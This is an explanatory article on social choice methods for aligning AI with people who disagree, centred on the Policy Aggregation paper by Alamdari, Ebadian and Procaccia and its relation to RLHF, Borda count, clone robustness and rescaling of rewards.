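# Soroush Ebadian's policy aggregation and the debate over social choice in AI alignment

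## The case for using social choice to align AI with people who disagree

Policy aggregation is the problem of deciding how an AI agent should act on behalf of several people who want different things from it. The name comes from *Policy Aggregation*, a paper that Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They approach the problem with tools from social choice theory, the study of rules, such as those used in elections, for turning many people's preferences into one collective decision. Their paper belongs to a wider debate about pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems reflect many people's differing values rather than one assumed standard. Most of that debate is about training chatbots.

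### How comparisons become behaviour

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process (MDP) to describe an agent that acts step by step. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, based on how much one person values it. For example, the owner of a delivery robot might assign +10 to an arrival and −1 to every minute of delay. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a good policy leads to a high total reward over time. For a language model, the policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt.

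Reward functions are often too hard to write by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Most people can recognise a scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to express that goal in terms of the robot's sensors. So they showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, asked which behaviour was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

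This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. Contractors first wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to fit a reward model, a scoring function that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored highly. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents reward modelling followed by policy optimisation as the standard method.

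The second step assumes that one set of scores fits everyone, which matters when people disagree. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response y a single score r(y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y to z at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 60 of 100 people prefer y to z, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether 60 people firmly wanted y and 40 firmly wanted z, or all 100 were wavering, each with a 60% chance of choosing y. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this view treats annotators as "interchangeable" and conflict between them as noise around a common truth.

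It is sometimes right to treat disagreement among annotators as error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that annotators can play. They can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority as a representative sample of the population. Disagreement is error when annotators stand in for the designers, so it makes sense to average it away. But when they act as representatives, a 60–40 split is not an error, and the designers need a moral argument for whichever way they settle it.

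Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and acknowledged that the result was aligned to "a specific group of people" and not to human values at large. But not every disagreement is a clash of values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers an annotator who scores a correct factual explanation at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. Such a person may have no stable preference, and a voting rule can't fix that because it needs preferences to work on.

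### Three voting rules, three winners

Even if the preferences are real and stable, combining them takes more than counting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) show why in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, using an example of 23 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
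| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, so with three options a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to each voter's next choice. C has six first places and drops out. Four of its voters move to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11.

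Ranked pairs is based on head-to-head contests. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The rule discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B wins. The same ballots have now made each option the winner under some respectable rule.

No voting rule is perfect, either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only method of combining rankings that meets four conditions is a dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking. The method must accept any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only how people rank those two. Theorists usually give up the fourth condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Borda count violates it in the example above. C finishes a point ahead of B, but if A withdrew,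 B would win because 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C. Relaxing this condition leaves many usable rules, so voting is still an option despite Arrow's theorem, but the rule should be chosen carefully.

Developers who use RLHF have, in a sense, already chosen a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealised conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses the same way Borda count does. With these 23 annotators, and every pair compared equally often, the model would rank C highest.

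### The position paper's case and its two proposals

Conitzer and colleagues, twelve authors who drew on a workshop held in Berkeley in December 2023, argue for using social choice in AI alignment. Their strongest ground is that anyone who pools feedback from people who disagree is aggregating preferences, whether or not anyone chose the rule. Social choice theorists have studied how such rules go wrong since the 1950s, and a developer who ignores their work is likely to repeat old mistakes. Conitzer and colleagues also expect wider input to make systems fairer, more accurate and easier for the public to accept. They can cite research on voting about matters of fact to support the claim about accuracy. Their prediction about public acceptance is plausible, but they offer no data for it.

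Much of the paper concerns choices made before anyone votes, including whom to ask and what form their feedback should take. Developers have recruited evaluators through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which gives a say to whoever happens to work there. The paper suggests using the sampling methods of citizens' assemblies, letting the affected population elect representatives, or letting people delegate their say to others. Feedback should be natural to give, informative about a person's values and usable in training. Open-ended comments are natural and informative, but were hard to use in training with the methods of 2024. Sorting responses alphabetically would be easy for people and usable in training, but would reveal nothing about their values.

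Deciding what people should vote on is harder in AI alignment than in an ordinary election. Nobody could vote sensibly on every possible setting of a neural network, so evaluators in RLHF judge a few responses to one prompt. But they could also vote on probability distributions over responses. This might be fairer on a controversial question, since any single answer will leave out considerations that matter to one side. A policy is a distribution over responses for every prompt, and this is where the position paper comes closest to policy aggregation.

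The paper sketches two approaches to combining the answers. The first, reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF), adds an explicit aggregation step to RLHF and comes in two versions.

In the simpler version, a jury replaces the single evaluator. Each juror ranks the responses to a prompt, a voting rule merges the rankings into one, and developers train the reward model on the merged ranking, then proceed with ordinary RLHF. In the other version, developers first train a model to predict how an evaluator with given features would rate a response. They then generate a large set of feature profiles that matches the affected population. For each response, the model predicts a rating for every profile, and a stated formula combines these into one social rating, which serves as the reward.

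The second approach, simulated collective decisions, uses the same predicted ratings but without a reward. The modelled evaluators vote on candidate responses, and the language model learns to imitate the winner. The vote could also elect several responses, which the system would present together as typical answers. The most radical variant uses no fine-tuning. Each time a user sends a prompt, the system generates many candidate responses, polls many simulated evaluators and returns the winner.

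Both the second version of RLCHF and the simulated votes depend heavily on a model's predictions. The paper expresses only a "hope" that the model can stand in for evaluators who resemble those in its training data. The model predicts the same ratings for two people with the same recorded features, however much they differ in other ways. A jury of actual people avoids this problem but needs several evaluators for each prompt, while RLHF can use just one.

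The paper sets an agenda and does not recommend a single rule. It discusses properties that a rule might need, such as insensitivity to near-duplicate options and resistance to strategic voting, and says their importance depends on the application. Even anonymity, the principle that everyone's ballot counts the same, is open to question, because some evaluators may be more experienced than others. The paper also leaves open whether there should be one system or several. Diners who disagree can go to different restaurants, but a national government may need one system for all its citizens. Several systems with different goals could also conflict.

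### What has followed

Developers have paid more attention to whom they consult than to how they combine the answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, gathered public input through the online deliberation platform Polis, turned it into a "constitution" of written principles and fine-tuned a language model to follow it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries who ranked four responses to each prompt. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with rankings that an OpenAI model produced from the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. No voting rule bound OpenAI to the results; it decided through internal review which changes to adopt, and left disagreement among the participants to future research. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the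 People, for the People*, observe that a few people at the centre still make many of the important design choices, and argue for collective input at every stage of development, starting with whether to build a system at all.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether it matters in practice whom developers ask and how they treat disagreement. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five dimensions, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

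The team then fine-tuned seven models on different subsets of these ratings. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the models' emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points. Training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7 points, and training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.4 points.

How the team handled disagreement among raters had larger effects. Compared with models without fine-tuning, toxicity fell by 0.242 when the team kept every rating, by 0.229 when it averaged them, by 0.158 when it took the majority view, and by only 0.039 when it kept just the cases where all raters agreed. A five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than a binary one (0.242 versus 0.198).

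These numbers count against majority voting and against discarding contested cases, but they support pluralism less than they seem to. Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, and it is a modest way to take dissent into account. The poor result for full consensus may partly reflect a shortage of data, since only about 15% of cases were free of disagreement. Ali and colleagues measured success as lower toxicity, scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which is itself a single standard. They did not test whether the people who had disagreed found the resulting models fairer.

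They also did not compare voting rules of the kind in the 23-voter example. Rachel Freedman, who co-wrote the position paper, has compared such rules. Her *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a pipeline close to the radical variant of simulated collective decisions. It represents each person by a short list of weights on a few shared reward functions, estimated from that person's own comparisons. A jury of these personal reward models ranks the candidate outputs, and the system returns the one that wins under a voting rule. When values shift, developers can keep the shared functions and fit weights for new jurors, which takes far fewer resources than retraining. If the jury comes from the last ω rounds of recruitment and the population's values drift by at most δ per round, out-of-date jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between jury and population.

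Freedman tried this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values were weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. With twenty comparisons per person, the fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on three questions under four rules: plurality, Borda count, instant runoff and Copeland's method, which counts the head-to-head contests an option wins. A jury from a single century chose the same answer under every rule in seven of nine cases, but a jury drawn from all three centuries did so on only one of the three questions. When asked whether women should have the same rights as men, the mixed jury most often chose a flat refusal on religious grounds under plurality and instant runoff. Under Borda count and Copeland's method, it most often chose an answer that gave women the vote in recognition of their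 war work.

Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups, but the results fit this only loosely. Jurors from the 20th century were almost as divided as the mixed jury, with an average correlation between their rankings of below 0.1, yet all four rules agreed on every question. Among the single-century juries, the rules disagreed in only two cases, both with jurors from the 21st century, who were less divided. Three questions are also too few to settle the matter. Freedman set the values of each century by hand, and a language model wrote and rated the answers, so the experiment shows how the method works but not how real populations would vote.

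The jury in this pipeline votes on one output at a time, from a short list. An agent in an MDP acts over many steps, so the options are whole policies. There are infinitely many of these, so nobody could rank them all on a ballot. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia set out to solve this problem.

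## How policy aggregation works and what its authors showed

The University of Toronto's *Student Alumni* page lists Soroush Ebadian as a PhD graduate who is now a researcher at Anthropic. Most of his papers in ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning research, are about voting, fair division or sortition, which is the selection of decision-makers by lot.

### Why adding up rewards is not enough

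In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to the obvious way of choosing a policy for several people, which is to add up their reward functions and find the best policy for the total. They argue that the chosen policy then depends on the scale of each person's rewards, which may be meaningless.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a robot that can clean or garden. Ana assigns 3 to cleaning and 0 to gardening, while Ben assigns 0 to cleaning and 2 to gardening. Cleaning has the higher total, 3 to 2, so the robot cleans. Doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change how he ranks the policies, but it raises gardening's total to 4, so the robot gardens instead.

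Ben would behave the same way with either set of numbers, so researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour can't tell which set is his. His behaviour would also stay the same under any other positive affine transformation, which multiplies a reward function by a positive number and adds a constant. There would be a case for counting Ben's larger numbers if they reflected a stronger desire, but economists and philosophers have long doubted that different people's utilities share a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues want a method that gives the same answer whichever set Ben has.

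Voting rules do this because they use only rankings, but an ordinary ballot would be far too long. The paper's experiment has 243 states and 6 actions, which gives about 10^189 policies even if the agent must take one fixed action in each state.

### Ranking policies by volume

The solution is to replace counting with geometry. Under any policy, the agent spends some share of its time taking each action in each state. Suppose a robot spends 30% of its time cleaning the kitchen, 20% idling in the kitchen and 50% cleaning the hall. If its owner assigns a reward of 10 to cleaning the kitchen, 2 to cleaning the hall and 0 to idling, the average reward per step is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. In general, a person's return from a policy is the dot product of these shares and the person's rewards, which is the sum of each share times its matching reward. The policy can also be calculated from the shares.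 This robot spends 50% of its time in the kitchen and 30% cleaning it, so when it is in the kitchen it cleans with probability 30/50, or 60%.

The shares in a list must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves. These conditions are all linear, so the possible lists form a flat-sided solid, the occupancy polytope, in which each point represents a policy. Policies that give a person the same return lie on a flat slice through the solid. Doubling the person's rewards doubles the return for each slice but does not move or tilt the slices.

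A policy's quantile for a person is the probability that a policy drawn at random from the polytope is no better for that person. If J_i(π) is person i's return from policy π, and F_i(v) is the fraction of the polytope's volume where person i's return is at most v, the quantile is F_i(J_i(π)). For Ana and Ben, the polytope is a line from "always garden" to "always clean". A policy of cleaning 70% of the time has a quantile of 0.7 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben, whatever the scale of their rewards.

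Exact volumes are hard to compute in many dimensions, but random sampling gives good estimates in reasonable time. The volumes depend on how designers describe the available actions, so adding near-copies of an action (clones) can change the quantiles.

### Vetoes and quantile fairness

Alamdari and colleagues first adapt the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. The idea is that a group with x% of the people should be able to veto x% of the options. A coalition of 60% of the people can therefore block a policy if every member prefers all the policies in some set to it, and that set takes up slightly more than 40% of the volume. The core consists of the policies that no coalition can block.

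To find one, the algorithm goes through the n people in turn and removes slightly less than 1/n of the polytope each time, starting with the policies the current person likes least. The cuts add up to less than the whole polytope, so some policies always remain, and no coalition can block them. Each member of a coalition has removed only policies that member likes no better than the remaining ones, so a set of policies that all members prefer to a remaining policy cannot overlap with their cuts. But a set large enough to block that policy would take up more than the entire polytope when combined with those cuts.

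The second idea, quantile fairness, protects individuals. A policy is q-quantile fair if F_i(J_i(π)) ≥ q for every person i. If q = 0.9, everyone likes the policy at least as much as 90% of all policies, so it is in everyone's top 10%. Alamdari and colleagues misleadingly describe such a policy as being among each person's "top q-fraction of policies", which here would mean the top 90%.

Some policy always has a quantile of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum showed in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d+1))^d of the volume on each side, a fraction that falls towards 1/e as d grows. For each person, the policies exactly as good as the centroid form such a cut, so at least that fraction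 of policies is no better for them than the centroid. Babichenko and colleagues, who introduced quantile fairness for dividing indivisible goods, could guarantee only half as much, assuming a conjecture by Paul Erdős holds.

A case with one state, three actions and three people shows that the bound cannot be improved. Each person dislikes a different action and is indifferent between the other two. The policies form a triangle, and the uniform policy takes each action with probability 1/3. For each person, the policies that are no better than the uniform one are those that take the disliked action at least a third of the time. These form a smaller triangle with sides two-thirds as long and (2/3)² = 4/9 of the area, so everyone has a quantile of 4/9. Any other policy takes some action more than a third of the time, which puts the person who dislikes that action below 4/9.

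In both the preprint and the NeurIPS version of the proof, Alamdari and colleagues mistakenly give each person a different action to like instead of one to dislike. The uniform policy then has a quantile of 5/9 for everyone, because 4/9 is the share of policies that are at least as good, not the share that are no better. Their example therefore doesn't prove that the bound is tight, but reversing the rewards fixes it, and the theorem still holds.

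The centroid itself would be a poor policy, since it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Another policy might have a quantile of 99% for everyone. The max-quantile rule finds the highest quantile q that everyone can have at once. For a trial value of q, the algorithm calculates the return each person needs to reach that quantile. It then uses a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to check whether any point in the polytope meets all these requirements. If so, it tries a higher q, and if not, a lower one. Halving the interval ten times locates the best q to within 0.001.

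Several policies may qualify at that value, and the algorithm chooses the one with the highest total return. This ensures that no other policy would be better for someone without being worse for someone else. But adding up returns brings back the scale problem unless designers first rescale each person's returns to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, as Alamdari and colleagues do in their theory.

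### Approval voting and Borda count

Alamdari and colleagues also adapt two ordinary voting rules. Under α-approval, each person approves of every policy whose quantile is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At α = 1 this becomes plurality, since people approve only of their optimal policies. Their version of Borda count adds up each policy's quantiles across all people, and the policy with the highest total wins.

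Neither rule protects everyone. In the three-person case, a person's quantile is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the action they dislike. With α = 0.9, people approve a policy only if p is at most about 5%, so at most two of them can approve. The winning policy therefore takes the third person's disliked action at least about 90% of the time. Under Borda count, the winning policy always takes one person's disliked action. That person has a quantile of 0 and the other two have 1, for a total of 2, while the uniform policy totals 4/3.

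The max-quantile rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how many people want something. Suppose 99 people share Ana's wish for cleaning and only Ben wants gardening. The rule still divides the robot's time equally, since any other split would lower someone's quantile below one half. Under a policy in the veto core, the robot cleans about 99% of the time, and under Borda count it cleans all the time. A designer who cares about group size has reason to prefer the veto core here, but the paper's experiment does not include the veto core.

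The voting rules are also harder to compute. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for plurality can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the highest possible number of approvals among n people. With 100 people, that is about a tenth. To prove this, Alamdari and colleagues treat people as points in a network and each link as a state in which the agent must favour one of the two people it connects, so linked people can't both get their optimal policy. The largest group that can be fully satisfied is then the largest set of points with no links between them, which is hard even to approximate.

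For α above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is also NP-hard. For α up to 1/e, it is easy if the volumes are known, because some policy has everyone's approval. The proofs do not cover the values in between. The complexity of Borda count is still open, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect it is NP-hard too. They show that any q-quantile fair policy achieves at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score. The hardness results apply to the worst case, and mixed-integer programs, which allow yes-or-no variables, can handle both rules on problems of moderate size.

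### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspection problem. Each of five warehouses is in a normal, risky or incident stage, which gives 3^5 = 243 states. At each step the agent has six possible actions: it can inspect one of the five warehouses, which returns that warehouse to normal, or do nothing. An uninspected warehouse moves from normal to risky, or from risky to incident, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8.

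Each person cared about certain warehouses and lost points for an incident in any of them. The penalty was 100 to 250 points times a personal multiplier, which ranged from 0.25 to the number of people. With ten people, one person's penalties could be 40 times as large as another's for the same incident. One scenario had five people who each cared about a different warehouse, and the other had ten people who cared about random subsets of the warehouses. The team estimated the quantiles from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten instances.

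The table gives two measures, both calculated after rescaling each person's returns to a 0 to 1 scale. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns. Higher is better, and it falls sharply if anyone does very badly. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of returns, and the egalitarian rule maximises the lowest return.

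| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |

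The max-quantile rule produced the most equal results in both scenarios. Its lead over Borda count was within the margin of error with five people but clear with ten. Borda count had slightly higher Nash welfare with ten people, though again within the margin of error. The utilitarian rule almost ignored one person. Each rule took less than ten minutes to run, after up to two hours of sampling per instance.

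Borda count does much better here than in the three-person case, and part of the reason may be how the team computed it. A person's returns across random policies cluster around a single peak. The program first checks that some policy gives everyone at least the return at their peak, then uses only the part of each person's curve above it. Extra return adds less and less to the quantile there, which favours compromise. In the three-person case the curve has the opposite shape, and Borda count sacrifices someone.

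### Would rescaling do as well?

The comparison with the utilitarian and egalitarian rules is weaker evidence for quantiles than it looks, because both rules used the raw rewards. The experimenters scaled people's rewards by very different multipliers, so the utilitarian rule favoured those with large ones. The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest raw return. Since the returns are penalties, that return tends to belong to the person with the largest multiplier, who may not be the one the policy serves worst.

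A simple fix would be to rescale each person's returns to run from 0 to 1 and then maximise their sum, their minimum or their geometric mean. This also gives the same answer for both versions of Ben. Alamdari and colleagues used this rescaling in their theory and to score the results, but they did not test a rule based on it against their own. Maximising the geometric mean of the rescaled returns maximises Nash welfare by definition, so that rule would have come first, or tied for first, in both Nash columns.

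Rescaling also has a long history in social choice. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that adding up utilities on a 0–1 scale is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries. Karni and Weymark list five other axiomatic arguments for it and add one of their own. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives the more practical reason that rescaling stops people from outweighing others by reporting extremely high utilities.

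Designers would still have to choose what to maximise. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of welfare functions that runs from egalitarian through Nash to utilitarian. They find that choosing a slightly different function can lead to a very different policy, and suggest giving decision-makers a short list that includes a near-optimal policy for every function in the family.

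The main reply to the rescaling objection is that a 0–1 scale depends only on each person's best and worst policies. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this criticism to Arrow, who noted that adding or removing an option can change the result even when everyone prefers the same alternative to it. Suppose Cara joins Ana and Ben and, like Ben, prefers gardening. On the 0–1 scale, gardening beats cleaning by 2 to 1. Then the robot gains a third option, burning rubbish. Ana likes it exactly as much as gardening, but Ben and Cara hate it so much that on their new scales burning is 0, cleaning is 0.9 and gardening is 1. Cleaning now wins by 2.8 to 2, even though all three prefer cleaning to burning.

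Quantiles reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the robot can't burn rubbish, it spends half its time cleaning under the max-quantile rule. Adding the option to burn rubbish changes the polytope from a line to a triangle, and the robot then spends about 76% of its time cleaning. Maximising the lowest rescaled return instead would raise the time spent cleaning from 50% to 91%.

The deeper disagreement is over how much strength of preference should count. Suppose 99% of policies score between 0.95 and 1 for someone on the 0–1 scale, and the rest are disasters. A rescaled rule treats a score of 0.95 as nearly ideal, but its quantile is only about 0.01, so the max-quantile rule treats it as almost the worst outcome. If the disasters are policies nobody would adopt, they are a poor basis for the scale, and the quantile is the better guide. But if the person really is almost indifferent between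 the other policies, the max-quantile rule could impose large losses on others to give this person a trivial gain.

A middle course is to rescale returns by how much they vary across all policies. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a result by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord that equalising the variance of people's utilities gives them equal voting power, under strong assumptions about what they know. It also warns that some people may then expect to lose from the compromise. The 500,000 random policies from the warehouse experiment would be enough to estimate these variances, so comparing both kinds of rescaling with quantiles would take little computation.

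## How policy aggregation differs from RLHF and from rival proposals

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia deliberately adapted Borda count to policies, while developers who use RLHF apply the same rule to responses, usually without intending to.

### Why RLHF amounts to Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF, though Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every response any score. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) be the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a gap of t between two scores. The scores fit best when no small change to any of them would improve the fit. At that point, every response y satisfies

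average of P(y ≻ z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where both averages run over the responses z that developers sampled for comparison. The left side is y's average share of the vote, which is its Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1. The right side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

With the 23 annotators from the earlier example, C wins an average of 54.3% of the vote in its two pairwise comparisons, B 52.2% and A 43.5%. The fitted scores reproduce these averages but not the cycle in the majority preferences. The model predicts that 51% of annotators prefer C to B, but 57% prefer B to C.

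One argument for Borda count, noted by Halpern and colleagues, is that it favours compromises over responses with a narrow but enthusiastic majority, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. It can also pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, and it ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, even though this harms poorer students far more than it helps the majority, who are only spared a little reading.

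Their experiment shows a related effect in real data, where two criteria conflict rather than two groups of people. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The team tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both sets. The team then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the bottom 1% of that range. This lowered the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

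Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of options before fitting the reward model, and discard the margin. This changes the rule the reward model follows to Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the 23-voter example, each of the three options wins one contest, so all three would get the same score.

### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

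Real reward models must score responses that nobody has compared, so they can't set each response's score separately. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied linear reward models, which score every response by adding up its features with the same set of weights. They proved that such a model, when fitted with Bradley–Terry or any of a broad family of similar methods, can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

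For example, suppose a model scores answers on accuracy and formality. All annotators care slightly about accuracy, while 60% strongly like formality and 40% strongly dislike it. In one comparison, the first answer is one unit more formal and one unit less accurate than the second. In another, the first answer is two units more formal and two units more accurate. Annotators choose based on formality in both comparisons, so the first answer gets 60% of the vote each time and the fitted gap in scores is 0.41 each time. The only weights that produce both gaps are about +0.30 for formality and −0.10 for accuracy. Given two equally formal answers, the model therefore scores the less accurate one higher, although every annotator prefers the more accurate one. Adding a third comparison, in which all annotators choose an answer that is a tenth of a unit more accurate, only moves the weight on accuracy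 to −0.04, because the difference in accuracy is so small that fitting it barely affects the total error.

Most reward models are not linear, but Halpern and colleagues report that Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy have extended the result to richer models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a partial remedy, an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model, though making it efficient for large numbers of responses remains an open problem. Policy aggregation avoids the failure if people's reward functions are correct, because its algorithms can always return a policy that no other policy improves on for everyone.

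### What each method compares an option with

Siththaranjan and colleagues also write the Borda score of a response y as the share of sampled responses that a person likes less than y, averaged across people. In policy aggregation, Alamdari and colleagues do the same with policies when they add up each person's quantiles. The formulas are identical apart from the treatment of ties and dividing by the number of people.

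RLHF compares a response with whatever developers sampled for that prompt, while policy aggregation compares a whole policy with a uniform draw from the occupancy polytope. An advantage of scoring whole policies is that a group that loses in one situation can get its way in another. If the same 60% of people win the vote on every prompt, RLHF cannot compensate the other 40%.

The methods also need different data. Pooled comparisons are enough to estimate an average of quantiles, but the max-quantile rule depends on the lowest quantile, so it requires data that show who holds which preferences.

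Uniform sampling suits the warehouse problem but not a chatbot, because almost every policy in a chatbot's polytope would produce gibberish. Any fluent chatbot would have a quantile close to 1 for everyone, so even a sample of 500,000 random policies would not distinguish a good fluent chatbot from a bad one. RLHF avoids this problem by comparing responses from a model that can already write. The survey by Halpern and colleagues, which Procaccia co-wrote, focuses on pairwise feedback for language models and cites *Policy Aggregation* only once, in a group of ten references.

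### Clones

Since both methods score an option against other options, adding near-duplicates can change the result. Suppose B appears twice in the 23-voter example, and annotators split evenly between the two copies. B's average share of the vote is now 51.4% and C's is 50.7%, so B overtakes C without anyone changing their mind. This is likely with language models because they often phrase the same answer in many ways.

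*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that the standard fit is sensitive to clones, or near-copies of a response, and proposed a weighted version that is not. Responses are points in space, with similar ones close together. Each response's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other sampled response, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third is added beside it, those two together weigh 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

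Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance scored highest before the clones were added, and art scored highest afterward. Under the weighted fit, adding clones hardly changed the average scores. The researchers built the case to expose the problem, and they say it doesn't show how often clones cause trouble in practice. The weights also depend on how developers measure similarity.

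Policy aggregation has the same weakness, which Alamdari and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose there is only one state, and one person wants action A while another wants action B. The max-quantile rule gives each action 50% of the time. If B is listed twice, as two actions with identical effects, A's share falls to about 29%, because the polytope changes from a line segment to a triangle. If p is the probability of A, the second person's quantile is (1 − p)², the share of the triangle where A's probability is at least p. The first person's is 1 − (1 − p)². The rule maximizes the lower quantile, which happens when the two are equal, so (1 − p)² = 1/2. With k copies of B, p = 1 − 2^(−1/k), which is about 13% for five copies and 7% for ten.

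Both people still have a quantile of one half, so the fairness measure does not reveal the problem. Whoever writes the list of actions can shift the outcome by describing one side's options in more detail. Borda count does not help because the two quantiles always add up to 1, so every policy ties. Rescaling each person's returns from 0 to 1 and maximising the lowest rescaled return keeps A at 50% however many copies there are. This counts in favour of rescaling, although it did worse than quantiles when the new option was terrible.

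Designers could merge actions that have the same effects and the same rewards for everyone. Near-copies are harder to handle. A weighting like the one for RLHF might work, but it would need a measure of how similar two actions are.

### The case for maximising welfare

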